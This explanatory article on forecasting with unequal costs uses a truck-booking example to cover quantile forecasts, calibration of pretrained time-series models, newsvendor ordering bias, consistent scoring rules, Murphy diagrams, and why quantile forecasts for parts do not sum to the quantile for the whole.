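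Deleting the sold-out days makes the estimate worse, because they tend to be the busiest. It is better to log refused requests, or to treat a sold-out day as evidence that demand was at least as high as sales. A shop can also overstock occasionally to learn how much it could sell. Researchers often avoid the problem by choosing cleaner data. *LLM-SAA* (2026) uses sales from the fashion retailer H&M but removes items that ran out of stock, which the retailer cannot do. Garza Ramírez filled days without sales with zeros, so a product that was unavailable all day counts as one that nobody wanted. The good coverage in that test is therefore for recorded sales, and coverage of demand may be worse.

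### Pretrained models

A firm with little past data can now use a model already trained on many time series from different fields, which forecasts a new series without being fitted to it. Most of the recent models of this kind output quantiles at fixed levels, according to the paper *$t_0$* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026). The usual levels run from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1.

Amazon's Chronos-2 forecasts a wider range of quantiles. *Chronos-2* (2025) explains that the model's extra quantiles at 0.01 and 0.99 improve coverage of rare events. *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (2026) lists 21 levels, including every multiple of 0.05 from 0.05 to 0.95, so the truck firm could read off its 0.75-quantile directly. A later paper on the model, *Chronos-2* (2026), reports a skill score of 51.4% for its quantile forecasts on GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark,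 compared with 42.6% for the earlier Chronos-Bolt. The score measures the reduction in pinball loss relative to a simple baseline. It averages over many levels, so it is a poor guide to accuracy at any single high quantile.

A model that forecasts only the nine usual quantile levels gives no 0.99-quantile. A firm that needs one must either assume a shape for the tail, as Amazon does, or use the 0.9-quantile instead. If demand is normally distributed and a shortage costs 99 times as much as an equal surplus, booking the 0.9-quantile makes the expected cost of errors about 2.3 times the minimum.

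*Beyond Accuracy* tested the calibration of several pretrained models and found that those whose ranges were too narrow overall were even more overconfident at the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles, the most extreme levels it tested. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), a November study, shows that average coverage can hide calibration errors. A model whose 0.75-quantile covers 85% of outcomes one day ahead and 65% a week ahead appears perfectly calibrated if the tester pools the two horizons.

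The same study tried recalibration, which selects the quantile level that achieved the desired coverage in the past. If a model's 0.75-quantile covered only 68% of outcomes and its 0.82-quantile covered 75%, a firm that wanted 75% coverage would use the 0.82-quantile. The researchers fitted the adjustment on the earliest 20% of forecasts in each dataset and tested it on the rest. Calibration improved for 62% of the combinations of model and dataset, with the largest gains where it had been worst. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) lists changing conditions among the main difficulties for such corrections.

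At a ratio of 0.75, a pretrained model that the firm has checked against its own records is probably a good starting point. The evidence does not yet support relying on such a model at 0.99, and a single depot would struggle to check its accuracy at that level. Over 500 days, a correct 0.99-quantile forecast should result in shortages on about five days and a 0.98-quantile forecast on about ten, but either could easily produce seven by chance.

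## Should the forecast itself carry the bias, and how should it be scored?

Once the truck firm has estimated its 0.75-quantile, the forecaster can send the buyer the mean, 100 trucks, and let the buyer add a margin, or send 113.5, the booking with the lowest expected cost. In principle, both lead to the same booking. The dispute is mostly about how people use a number when they don't know how someone else arrived at it.

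### The case for an unbiased forecast

Suppose the forecaster sends 113.5, and the buyer mistakes it for the mean and adds the usual 13.5, so the firm books 127 trucks. For the depot with normal demand (mean 100, standard deviation 20), errors then cost about 3,030 a day, compared with 2,540 at the right booking and 3,190 at the mean. The second margin cancels three-quarters of the saving from the first. If a depot manager adds a third, the firm books 140.5 trucks and errors cost about 4,110 a day, far more than with no margin at all.

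A forecast also tends to have several users. The truck buyer wants 113.5 trucks. The warehouse that loads them may face the opposite imbalance in costs, as in the earlier example where an idle hour costs twice as much as an hour short. In that case its critical ratio is one third, and it should roster for about 91 trucks. The finance department wants the mean, because it budgets for average spending. A forecast padded for the buyer would lead the warehouse to overstaff, which is its more expensive error.

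Someone who receives only a padded number also can't recover the mean and standard deviation behind it. A 0.75-quantile of 113.5 could come from a depot with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, or from one with a mean of 110.1 and a standard deviation of 5. Without refunds, when the ratio is 0.375, the first depot should book 93.6 trucks and the second 108.5.

That is also an argument against sending only the mean. *Coherence is not enough* (Hu and Kang, 2026) describes two shops that must share 85 units of stock. Their mean demands are 40 and 60. A missing unit costs nine times as much as a spare one at the first shop and 1.5 times as much at the second. If the standard deviations of demand are 20 and 10, the cheapest split is about 51 and 34 units, but if they are 6.7 and 30, the cheapest split is about 46 and 39. The means are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only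 the means can get both splits right.

### The case for building the margin in

If software turns the forecast straight into an order, nobody adds a margin later, so the forecast itself has to be the booking with the lowest expected cost. The forecaster also knows how uncertain each week is. A buyer who sees only the mean can do little more than add a constant margin, and in the quietest week of the earlier example that cost more than adding no margin.

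People also add margins badly, even when they know the costs and the probabilities. In *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, Schweitzer and Cachon (2000) asked MBA students to order stock of an imaginary product that sold for 12 francs and was worthless if left over. It cost 3 francs in some rounds, for a critical ratio of 0.75, and 9 francs in others, for a ratio of 0.25. Students knew that every demand from 1 to 300 was equally likely, and they could look up the profit distribution for any order. They made 15 decisions at each cost and saw the actual demand after each one.

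The second experiment used students who had studied the newsvendor problem in class. Some faced demand between 901 and 1,200, so that they could not lose money however much they ordered.

| Group and demand range | Critical ratio | Best order | Average order |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 1 to 300 | 0.75 | 225 | 177 |
| First experiment, 1 to 300 | 0.25 | 75 | 134 |
| Trained students, 1 to 300 | 0.75 | 225 | 187 |
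| Trained students, 1 to 300 | 0.25 | 75 | 142 |
| Trained students, 901 to 1,200 | 0.75 | 1,125 | 1,093 |
| Trained students, 901 to 1,200 | 0.25 | 975 | 1,022 |

Every average order lies between mean demand and the best order. Dislike of risk cannot explain this, because it would lower orders at both costs, and dislike of running out cannot explain it either, because it would raise them. Schweitzer and Cachon suggest that people either start from mean demand and adjust too little, or dislike ordering more or less than actual demand. Fifteen rounds of feedback produced no significant improvement. In the first experiment, the average order gave up 5% of the expected profit on the cheap product and 61% on the expensive one, which had a thin margin.

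The participants were students playing for small stakes, since the researchers drew one at random to pay in cash. But the pattern has held up in a later study. Davis, Flicker and colleagues (2023), in *Replication Report for "Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem"*, used the same two ratios and planned for 40 students at each of two universities. The University of Texas at Dallas' project page on *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem* lists the result as a full replication. It is less clear whether practice corrects the bias. A later paper by Deck, "Experience Minimizes the Pull-to-Center Effect in Newsvendor Decisions", challenges the earlier finding that the mistake persists, according to *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right* from the University of Alabama's Culverhouse College of Business.

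Schweitzer and Cachon cite 1996 work by Fisher and Raman at a fashion manufacturer, where an algorithm based on the newsvendor problem raised profits by about 60% over the managers' own decisions. The managers had ordered systematically less than the algorithm recommended. The gain includes everything the algorithm did better, not just its choice of margin.

At the ratio of 0.75, students in the first experiment moved on average about 36% of the way from the mean to the best order. A truck buyer who did the same would book 104.9 trucks and lose about 2,800 a day, which is 260 more than with the best booking but 390 less than with the mean. At these prices, a buyer who adds too small a margin does less harm than two people who each add a full one.

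### When the forecaster doesn't pay for the surplus

A forecast with a built-in margin is cheapest only if the margin reflects the costs of whoever acts on it. In *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, Cohen, Ho and colleagues (2003) studied a large chip manufacturer and one of its equipment suppliers. The manufacturer sent the supplier "soft orders", which were forecasts of its machine purchases that it could change or cancel. Forecasting too few machines could leave a factory short of equipment, but forecasting too many cost the manufacturer nothing directly, because the supplier bore the risk of building unwanted machines.

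The soft orders were too high on average, as those costs would suggest. Of the 143 in the researchers' sample, the manufacturer cancelled 43 and changed the delivery date of 76 others. The supplier learned from this to largely ignore the forecasts and wait for better information before starting work on machines that typically took three to five months to make. Inflating the forecasts therefore gave the manufacturer little protection against shortages and made them less useful to a supplier that might have acted on honest ones.

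Cohen and colleagues mention a similar problem at Boeing. Its suppliers distrusted its optimistic forecast for 1997 and could not fill its large orders, but their caution looked wise a year later, after the Asian financial crisis.

The same thing can happen less visibly within a single firm. A sales team that suffers from empty shelves but doesn't pay for the warehouse has a reason to forecast high, and the people who use its forecasts have a reason to lower them. The firm could charge the team for surplus stock, or ask for the forecast and the order separately and record both.

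### Sending several quantiles

As a compromise, a forecaster can send the mean along with the 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 quantiles, each clearly labeled. The finance department uses the mean, the truck buyer uses the 0.75-quantile, and the warehouse estimates its one-third quantile by linear interpolation between the 0.25- and 0.5-quantiles. If the truck buyer's ratio changes to 0.8, interpolating between the 0.75-quantile of 113.5 and the 0.9-quantile of 125.6 gives 117.5 trucks, close to the exact answer of 116.8.

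The buyer needs the whole predictive distribution, rather than a list of quantiles, if the last-minute premium rises with each truck or the haulier charges a call-out fee. Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2021), in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, point out that well-established methods can find the best action for any decision problem once a full distribution is available, but that single-number forecasts remain ubiquitous.

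This seems the best arrangement for most firms, since it lets the forecaster estimate the uncertainty and the buyer supply the prices. It assumes the buyer will choose the quantile by formula instead of judgement, and it needs a clear rule against adding a margin to a number that already has one. When a planning system has room for only one number, the firm should still store the forecast and the booking in different fields. Otherwise somebody will eventually train a model on padded numbers or report them to the board as expected demand.

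### Scoring the number that was asked for

A forecaster can be marked down for sending the right number. Suppose the firm compares three forecasters by squared error. The first two have the same model of the normal depot, but one reports the mean and the other the 0.75-quantile. The third reports the mean from a weaker model, whose errors have a standard deviation of 24 instead of 20.

| Reported number | Expected squared error | Expected error cost if the firm books it |
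|---|---|---|
| Mean from the better model | 400 | 3,190 |
| 0.75-quantile from the better model | 582 | 2,540 |
| Mean from the weaker model | 576 | 3,830 |

The correct quantile forecast ranks last on squared error. A manager who therefore switched to the weaker model's forecasts would add 1,290 a day to the cost of errors. The quantile forecast would also fail any check for bias.

Gneiting traces this kind of mistake to the request, before anyone has calculated a score. Firms ask for "a forecast" or "the best prediction" without saying what best means, so one forecaster reports a mean, another a median, and a third a high quantile because running short worries them. He argues that the requester must do one of two things:

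- disclose the scoring function in advance, so that the forecaster can report whatever number has the lowest expected score; or
- name the quantity wanted, such as the mean or the 0.75-quantile, and then use a scoring function that is consistent for it.

A scoring function $S(x,y)$, where $x$ is the forecast and $y$ the outcome, is consistent for a quantity $t$ if

$$E[S(t,Y)] \le E[S(x,Y)]$$

for every alternative forecast $x$ and every predictive distribution of the outcome $Y$. It is strictly consistent if only the requested quantity achieves the minimum. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean, and pinball loss is consistent for a quantile. In the truck example, the firm could ask for means and compare 400 with 576, or ask for 0.75-quantiles and compare an expected cost of 2,540 with 3,050. The weaker model comes second either way.

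Gneiting used a simulation to show what can go wrong otherwise. He generated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared four forecasters. The statistician knew the process and reported each day's true mean. The optimist always forecast 5, and the pessimist always forecast 0.05. The fourth forecaster knew what the statistician knew and also knew each scoring function in advance. The relative error in the last column is the error divided by the forecast instead of the outcome.

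| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Told the score in advance | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Without the fourth forecaster, the pessimist wins on absolute error and absolute percentage error, and the optimist wins on relative error, although neither knows anything about the day in question. The fourth forecaster does at least as well as the others on every measure. For absolute percentage error, the score that businesses use most, the winning forecast was barely above zero. A firm that rewards low percentage errors on erratic products therefore encourages forecasts that are too low.

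Hu and Kang found a reversal of the same kind in real data. They forecast overnight trips to 76 Australian regions one quarter ahead, for each of the 28 quarters from 2011 to 2017. They took two forecasts from each predictive distribution, the mean and the 0.8-quantile. The 0.8-quantile minimizes expected cost when being one trip short costs four times as much as having one spare. They scaled the errors so that large regions would not dominate the averages.

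| Score (lower is better) | Mean report | 0.8-quantile report | Starting points where the mean report won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:1 loss | 2.61 | 1.67 | 0 of 28 |
| Squared error | 1.31 | 1.49 | 19 of 28 |

The two reports came from the same models and the same data, so the choice of score must have reversed the ranking. The squared-error result is weak because the 95% interval for the difference just includes zero, and Hu and Kang call the reversal descriptive.

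The size of the differences also suggests that the forecasts were flawed. If their normal distributions had been right, reporting the 0.8-quantile should have raised the squared error by about 71% and reduced the 4:1 loss by 30%. Instead, the squared error rose by only 14% and the 4:1 loss fell by 36%. Most likely, trips ran above the mean forecasts in those years, which made a high forecast look better on both scores than it would in a typical period.

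A quantile forecast can score well in a comparison and still be wrong, since the other forecasts may all be worse. Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle (2023), in *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality*, check whether forecasts need correction by running a quantile regression of the outcomes on the forecasts. If they need none, the fitted line has an intercept of zero and a slope of one. They applied the test to forecasts of extreme daily losses on the S&P 500 index, which tended to understate the risk in calm periods and overstate it in stressful ones. A truck firm whose forecasts had the same fault could cover demand on exactly 75% of days over a year while running short too often in quiet weeks and wasting trucks in busy ones.

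### Murphy diagrams

Naming the quantity still leaves a choice of scores, because many functions are consistent for the same quantile. Pinball loss treats every truck alike, but a firm might care more about errors on its busiest days. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, show that every consistent score for a quantile is a weighted sum of very simple ones. For a quantile at level $\alpha$ and a threshold $\theta$, the simple score is

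$$S_{\alpha,\theta}(x,y) = \begin{cases}1-\alpha & \text{if } y \le \theta < x,\\ \alpha & \text{if } x \le \theta < y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each threshold corresponds to the decision about one truck. Suppose $\alpha = 0.75$ and each score is multiplied by 400, the sum of the two unit costs. If the forecast led the firm to book the 105th truck and demand was 104, the score is 100. If the firm didn't book that truck and needed it, the score is 300. The sum of the scores for all the trucks is the day's error cost.

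A Murphy diagram plots each forecaster's average simple score against the threshold. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, that forecaster is at least as good under every consistent score. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on which trucks matter most.

Suppose Anna and Ben each forecast the 0.75-quantile of demand on two days, and demand turns out to be 90 and 130. Anna forecasts 95 and 115, and Ben forecasts 105 and 130. Anna's errors cost 5,000 and Ben's 1,500, so Ben looks better. But Anna's curve is lower for thresholds between 95 and 105, while Ben's is lower only between 115 and 130. A firm whose yard holds at most 110 trucks would have 110 on the busy day with either forecast, so for that firm Anna's errors cost 500 and Ben's 1,500. A real diagram would average over hundreds of days and show confidence bands, because two days are too few to show which forecaster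 is better.

A Murphy diagram for 0.75-quantiles doesn't help a firm that is unsure whether 0.75 is the right level, because the diagram's horizontal axis shows the threshold, not the ratio of costs. Ehm and colleagues provide a way around this for forecasters who supply whole distributions. For a single truck, say the 115th, the firm can read off each forecaster's probability that the truck will be needed. Booking it lowers the expected cost if that probability exceeds $c_o/(c_u+c_o)$, which is 0.25 at the truck firm's prices. For yes-or-no forecasts like this, the horizontal axis of the diagram is that cost ratio. If the firm knows only that the ratio is between 0.15 and 0.35, and one forecaster's curve is lower throughout that range, it can choose that forecaster for decisions about the 115th truck.

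A difference between two curves may be due to chance. Yen and Yen developed a formal test of whether a benchmark forecast is at least as good as a competitor under every consistent score. In one simulation, two forecasts of a mean were equally good under squared error but not under another consistent score. Their test usually detected the difference, while a standard test using squared error rarely did. When they applied their test to forecasts of annual US economic growth, the average of the experts' forecasts did at least as well as an individual expert's under every consistent score.

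### What ratio do past forecasts imply?

Many firms have years of forecasts or bookings but no record of the costs behind them. In *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) assume that the forecaster was minimising a loss from a known family, and estimate the degree of asymmetry that would make the observed forecasts the best ones.

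With constant unit costs, the simplest estimate of the critical ratio is the share of days on which demand stayed at or below the forecast. Suppose the truck firm's bookings covered demand on 164 of the last 200 days. The implied ratio is 0.82, as if a missing truck cost about 4.6 times as much as a spare one. If the 200 days are independent, the standard error is about 0.027, so the data are consistent with a missing truck costing about 3.3 to 7 times as much.

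The estimate also depends on the family of losses, which the analyst has to choose first. If the firm was instead minimising asymmetric squared loss, the estimate is the share of total absolute error that came from surpluses. For normal demand, a booking that covers 82% of days gives a share of about 0.91, so the same record implies that shortages weigh about ten times as much as surpluses.

The method also includes a test of that choice. If the forecaster used the available information well and faced a constant ratio, nothing known in advance should help predict which days the booking will fall short. If shortages were more common when the order book was full, either the forecaster ignored the order book or the ratio changed with it. *Estimating Loss Function Parameters*, a 2002 working paper by the same researchers, applied the method to IMF and OECD forecasts of budget deficits in the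 G7 countries and found that allowing for asymmetric loss could significantly change whether the forecasts were judged rational. Their *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2005) concludes that the usual tests have little ability to tell an irrational forecaster from one with unequal costs.

Schmidt and colleagues think the data cannot support even this. Since many losses share the same best forecast, past forecasts can show at most which quantile or expectile the forecaster was reporting. Their method lets the level of that quantile or expectile change with circumstances. They applied it to the US Federal Reserve's forecasts of economic growth and to a European weather centre's forecasts of daily rainfall in London, and both sets of forecasts showed signs of overstatement when the forecasters expected extreme events. If a truck planner padded forecasts only before a predicted surge, they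 would show a similar pattern, and a single average ratio would hide it.

Cohen and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the equipment supplier's decisions about when to start work. Starting early risked cancellation or a finished machine standing idle, while starting late risked a late delivery. The supplier's choices made sense if it thought cancellation cost about twice as much as delay, and holding a finished machine about three times as much as delay. These figures come from one supplier and one customer, and the researchers had to assume that the supplier weighed its costs rationally.

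The ordering experiments suggest that this assumption can be badly wrong. Schweitzer and Cachon's students ordered 177 wodgets when demand was equally likely to be anything up to 300, which implies a ratio of 0.59. An analyst who saw only the orders would conclude that a missing wodget cost 1.4 times as much as a spare one, when it actually cost three times as much. For the expensive product, the implied figure was 0.8 and the true one was a third. When a firm knows its prices, the gap between the implied and actual ratios is more informative than the implied ratio alone. If the truck firm books as though a missing truck cost 4.6 times as much as a spare one, but the figure under its contracts is three, it should find out whether its planners are counting something that isn't on the invoices, such as customers lost after a late delivery, or whether two people are each adding a margin.

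## Why do the cheapest forecasts for the parts not add up to the cheapest forecast for the whole?

Suppose the truck firm runs four depots. Demand at each is normal, with a mean of 25 trucks and a standard deviation of 10, and is independent of the others. The variances of independent demands add, so the firm's total demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, as in the earlier examples. At the critical ratio of 0.75, the cheapest booking is 31.7 trucks for each depot, or 127 for all four, but 113.5 for the firm as a whole. Both figures come from the same correct predictive distributions, so the difference is not a forecasting mistake.

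The difference arises because errors at different depots partly cancel. If each depot books 31.7 trucks, each runs short on one day in four, and at least one runs short on 68% of days. But total demand exceeds the combined booking of about 127 trucks on only 9% of days. When a depot runs short, the others usually have enough spare trucks to cover it.

### Can the trucks move?

Spare trucks at one depot help another only if they can get there in time. The table shows the expected daily cost of errors for the two totals, each spread evenly over the depots, if each missing truck costs 300 and each spare truck costs 100.

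| Total booked | Trucks move freely between depots | Trucks stay where they are |
|---|---|---|
| 113.5 | 2,540 | 5,390 |
| 127 | 3,030 | 5,080 |

Booking 127 trucks costs 19% more than booking 113.5 if trucks can move between depots, but booking 113.5 costs 6% more than booking 127 if they can't. A head office that cuts the depots' requests to match its own quantile saves money only if it can reassign trucks once each depot knows its demand.

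Being able to move trucks between depots is worth far more than choosing the right total. With the best booking in each case, it halves the cost of errors, from 5,080 to 2,540 a day. Eppen (1979), in *Effects of Centralization on Expected Costs in a Multi-Location Newsboy Problem*, analysed this effect, now called pooling, for sites with normally distributed demand and the same costs. He showed that if the sites' demands are uncorrelated and have the same distribution, the cost of a pooled system grows with the square root of the number of sites, while the cost of separate sites grows in proportion to the number. Pooling therefore saves half of the cost with four depots and three-quarters with sixteen.

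The saving depends on how closely the depots' demands move together. In the next table, every pair of depots has the same correlation, and trucks move freely.

| Correlation between depots | Firm's cheapest booking | Expected cost of errors |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 108.5 | 1,610 |
| 0 | 113.5 | 2,540 |
| 0.2 | 117.1 | 3,220 |
| 0.5 | 121.3 | 4,020 |
| 1 | 127.0 | 5,080 |

If demand at the depots has a correlation of 1, they are all busy on the same days, no depot has a truck to lend, and the cheapest forecasts for the depots add up to the cheapest forecast for the firm. Demand at depots that serve the same retailers may be more correlated before Christmas than in ordinary weeks, so a planner who estimates the correlation from quiet months could book too few trucks for December.

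Most firms can move trucks between depots, but at a cost. *On the effect of centralization on expected costs* (1991) extends Eppen's model to include transport costs. In the truck example, moving one spare truck to a depot that is short saves 400 before transport, because the firm avoids an 800 hire but gives up a 400 refund. If the move costs 200, the firm keeps half of that saving, and its expected cost for any total is halfway between the two columns of the first table. The best total is then 118.5 trucks, compared with 115.6 if a move costs 100 and 122.3 if it costs 300. If a move costs 400 or more, the firm gains nothing by moving trucks, and the depots should book 127 between them.

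### Means add, quantiles seldom do

The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, whether or not the parts are related. So a firm that forecasts only means can expect its forecasts for the parts to add up to its forecast for the whole, and a mismatch indicates an error.

Quantiles follow a different rule. For normal demand, the 0.75-quantile is the mean plus 0.674 standard deviations, and standard deviations do not add unless the correlation is perfect. The sum of the parts' quantiles at level $\alpha$ therefore differs from the quantile of the whole by

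$$z_\alpha\left(\sum_i \sigma_i - \sigma_{\text{total}}\right),$$

where $z_\alpha$ is the standard normal quantile, $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation of part $i$ and $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ that of the whole. For the four depots this is 0.674 × (40 − 20), or 13.5 trucks. When shortages are the cheaper error, $z_\alpha$ is negative and the difference changes sign. At the ratio of 0.375 that applies without refunds, each depot should book 21.8 trucks, a total of 87.3, while the firm should book 93.6.

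Drawing on earlier work on dependence, Hu and Kang give the exact condition for distributions in general. If the parts have continuous distributions, their quantiles add at every level only if all the parts rise and fall together, so that a day at the 90th percentile for one depot is at the 90th percentile for all of them. This is because quantiles that add at every level give the total the same distribution it would have if demand at all the depots rose and fell together. Only that pattern of demand gives the total the largest variance possible for those depots.

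The sum of the quantiles can also be too low when shortages cost more than surpluses. Hu and Kang's example has two independent events, each with a probability of 4%. Suppose each event is a depot needing a crane truck on a given day, and a missing crane costs 19 times as much as an idle one, for a critical ratio of 0.95. Each depot needs no crane on 96% of days, so each should book none. But at least one depot needs a crane on 7.8% of days, which is above 5%, so the firm should book one for them to share. Pooling still lowers the expected cost, in this case by raising the total booking from zero to one.

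Skewed demand can also make the best forecast for the whole larger than the sum of the best forecasts for the parts, even at ordinary critical ratios. Suppose two depots have independent exponential demand, each with a mean of 50 trucks, and the critical ratio is 0.6. Each depot should book 45.8 trucks, or 91.6 in total, but the firm should book 101.1 if trucks can move between depots. At the usual ratio of 0.75, the firm should book 134.6 trucks, which is less than the depots' total of 138.6.

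The same problem arises in financial risk, where a bank adds up the possible losses of its departments. The standard measure, value-at-risk, is a quantile of the loss. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (Emmer, Kratz and Tasche, 2013) lists cases in which the sum of the parts' quantiles is never lower than the quantile of the total. One is the family of elliptical distributions, which includes the normal, at any level above one half. Another result is that, for independent losses with the same heavy-tailed distribution, the sum is too low at very high levels only if the tail is so heavy that the mean is infinite. Truck demand is unlikely to have such a tail, but the crane example shows that the sum can be too low without one when demand is rare and lumpy.

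A planner who knows only the quantiles at each site can tell little about the total. For the two shops in the earlier stock-sharing example, with mean demands of 40 and 60, Hu and Kang calculate that the 0.95-quantile of total demand could be anywhere from 114 to 166, depending on how the shops' demands are related. If they are independent, it is 141. The two shops' 0.95-quantiles add up to 155, which is too high if demands are independent but below the worst case of 166.

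### No linear rule keeps every quantile right

A firm might try to avoid the problem by adjusting its forecasts until they add up. Most reconciliation methods do this with a linear rule, in which each adjusted forecast is a weighted sum of the base forecasts, sometimes plus a constant. The firm can apply the rule to the base quantiles, or it can apply the rule to the whole predictive distribution and then calculate the quantiles.

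For means, both orders give the same answer. Hu and Kang prove that for quantiles they generally don't. For any level $\alpha$ other than 0.5, the two orders agree for every set of independent normal base distributions if and only if each adjusted forecast depends on at most one base forecast, with a positive weight. The proof is short. Let the weights for one adjusted forecast be $m_1, \dots, m_n$ and the base standard deviations $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n$. Both orders give the same mean, so they agree only if

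$$z_\alpha\sum_j m_j\sigma_j = z_\alpha\sqrt{\sum_j m_j^2\sigma_j^2}.$$

Since $z_\alpha$ is not zero, it can be divided out. Squaring both sides and cancelling the terms they share leaves

$$\sum_{j<k} m_j m_k \sigma_j\sigma_k = 0.$$

This must hold for all positive standard deviations, so every product $m_j m_k$ must be zero. At most one weight can then be nonzero, and it must be positive because the square root is positive.

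No reconciliation rule can meet this condition for a hierarchy with at least two parts that vary freely. The adjusted depot forecasts must add up to the adjusted total whatever the base forecasts were, so the total's weight on each base forecast is the sum of the depots' weights on it. Positive weights can't cancel, and the total may have only one, so every adjusted depot forecast would have to be a fixed share of the same base forecast. But a reconciliation rule should also leave forecasts unchanged if they already add up, and fixed shares cannot reproduce depot forecasts of both 30 + 20 and 20 + 30.

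Under the theorem, no rule works for every distribution, but a rule may still work for some. The theorem also excludes the median, which equals the mean when demand is normally distributed.

### How large is the gap in real data?

Hu and Kang measured this difference in the Australian tourism forecasts described earlier, where 76 regions make up eight states and a national total. They calculated the national 0.95-quantile in two ways from the same regional forecasts. The first method added up the 76 regional 0.95-quantiles. The second added up the regional distributions, allowing for the correlations between them, and took the 0.95-quantile of the national total.

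The first answer was higher in all 28 quarters, by 3.18 to 3.28 million overnight trips. The median gap was 159.9% of the width of the national 90% interval, the range that should contain the outcome nine times out of ten. For the states, it was 64.3%. A different reconciliation method, which adjusts all the levels together, gave smaller gaps of 115.3% for the country and 38.5% for the states.

These figures imply that the regional standard deviations add up to about 4.2 times the national one. The sum of the regional quantiles is therefore almost seven national standard deviations above the mean, while the correct 0.95-quantile is only 1.6 above it. A national supplier who stocked that sum as a 95% safety level would hold enough for a level of quarterly demand that should practically never occur.

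The gap depends on the correlations between regional errors, which Hu and Kang estimated with a method that pulls them towards zero. This may make the errors look more independent than they are and overstate the gap. The forecasts also assume normally distributed errors, and Hu and Kang say that one data set can't show how common gaps of this size are. A firm with four depots should expect a much smaller gap, but one with hundreds of shops could easily see a gap this large.

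### Expectiles and LINEX forecasts

Expectiles, the cheapest forecasts under asymmetric squared loss, also don't generally add up, but they behave more predictably. Emmer and colleagues report that the expectile of the whole is never more than the sum of the parts' expectiles when the level is one half or more, and never less when the level is one half or less. *Statistical inference for expectile-based risk measures* (2016) adds that one half is the exact boundary. Unlike the rule for quantiles, this holds for every distribution, including those with rare events like the crane days.

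According to a formula in Emmer and colleagues, the 0.75-expectile of demand is the highest weighted average of daily demand possible when no day may have more than three times the weight of another. To reach it, the planner gives the heavier weight to days with demand above the expectile. When the planner calculates a separate expectile for each depot, the heavier weight can go to that depot's own busiest days. For the total, one set of weights has to serve all the depots, so the expectile of the total can't be higher than the sum of the depots' expectiles.

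The same formula shows why expectiles may not add even when depots rise and fall together. Suppose quiet, normal and busy days are equally likely. Depot A needs 0, 0 and 30 trucks on those days, and depot B needs 0, 30 and 30. The 0.75-expectiles are 18 for A and 25.7 for B, a sum of 43.7, but the expectile of the total is 42. The difference arises because the normal day gets the heavier weight when calculating B's expectile but not when calculating the total's. The 0.75-quantiles, 30 and 30, do add up to the total's 60. Expectiles add exactly if the depots' demands have a perfect linear correlation.

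This orderly behaviour is rare. *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) shows that expectiles at levels of one half or more, which include the mean, are the only "coherent" risk measures that depend only on the distribution and have a strictly consistent scoring function. In finance, "coherent" means that the value for the whole never exceeds the sum of the values for the parts, and that some simpler properties hold. It does not require forecasts to add up.

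Under LINEX loss, the depots' best forecasts add up exactly to the best forecast for the total if the depots' demands are independent and every depot and the head office use the same $a$ per truck. The best forecast is, as before, $\frac{1}{a}\ln E[e^{aD}]$. When demands are independent, $E[e^{aD}]$ for the total is the product of the depots' values, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum.

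If demands are positively correlated, though, the whole exceeds the sum of the parts. The table compares the four depots' forecasts with the firm's.

| Forecast | Sum of the four depots | Firm, independent depots | Firm, perfectly correlated depots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.75-quantile | 127.0 | 113.5 | 127.0 |
| 0.75-expectile | 117.5 | 108.7 | 117.5 |
| LINEX, $a = 0.05$ | 110 | 110 | 140 |

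When bookings are quantiles, checking that the depot bookings add up to the national booking therefore tests whether the depots are busy at the same time. Under LINEX loss, the same check tests whether their demands are independent.

### Dividing the firm's booking among the depots

When trucks can move, the firm still needs to divide the cost of its 113.5 trucks among four budgets. Banks face the same problem with their reserves, and Emmer and colleagues describe a solution that works for both quantiles and expectiles if the distributions are smooth enough. Each part's contribution is the rate at which the total would grow if that part became slightly larger. Doubling every demand doubles the quantile, so the contributions add up exactly to the total.

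For the 0.75-quantile, a depot's contribution is its average demand on days when the firm needs exactly 113.5 trucks. Four identical depots contribute 28.4 each. If their standard deviations are 16, 8, 8 and 4 instead, the total still has a standard deviation of 20, and the 13.5-truck margin divides into about 8.6, 2.2, 2.2 and 0.5. The first depot accounts for 64% of the margin because each depot's share is proportional to its variance when depots are independent. These contributions are a fair way to divide the cost of the trucks, but a depot that has to manage on its own trucks should still book the quantile of its own demand.

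### Coherence or the smallest absolute error?

Firms that don't use unequal costs meet the same problem through their accuracy measures. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022), a commentary by Kolassa, argues that they usually have to choose between forecasts that add up and forecasts that minimise mean absolute error (MAE) or mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). The median minimises expected absolute error, and the medians of skewed demands generally don't add up to the median of their total. The best forecast for percentage error is lower still, because the same miss is a larger percentage of a small demand. Only squared error, or a weighted sum of squared errors, gives forecasts that always add up.

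His example has two series, each with a right-skewed distribution and a mean of 2. The table shows the best forecast for the total under each measure, at three correlations.

| Measure | Sum of the two best forecasts | Best for the total, uncorrelated | Correlation 0.78 | Correlation −0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Absolute error | 3.356 | 3.672 | 3.420 | 3.828 |
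| Absolute percentage error | 1.386 | 2.674 | 1.667 | 3.556 |

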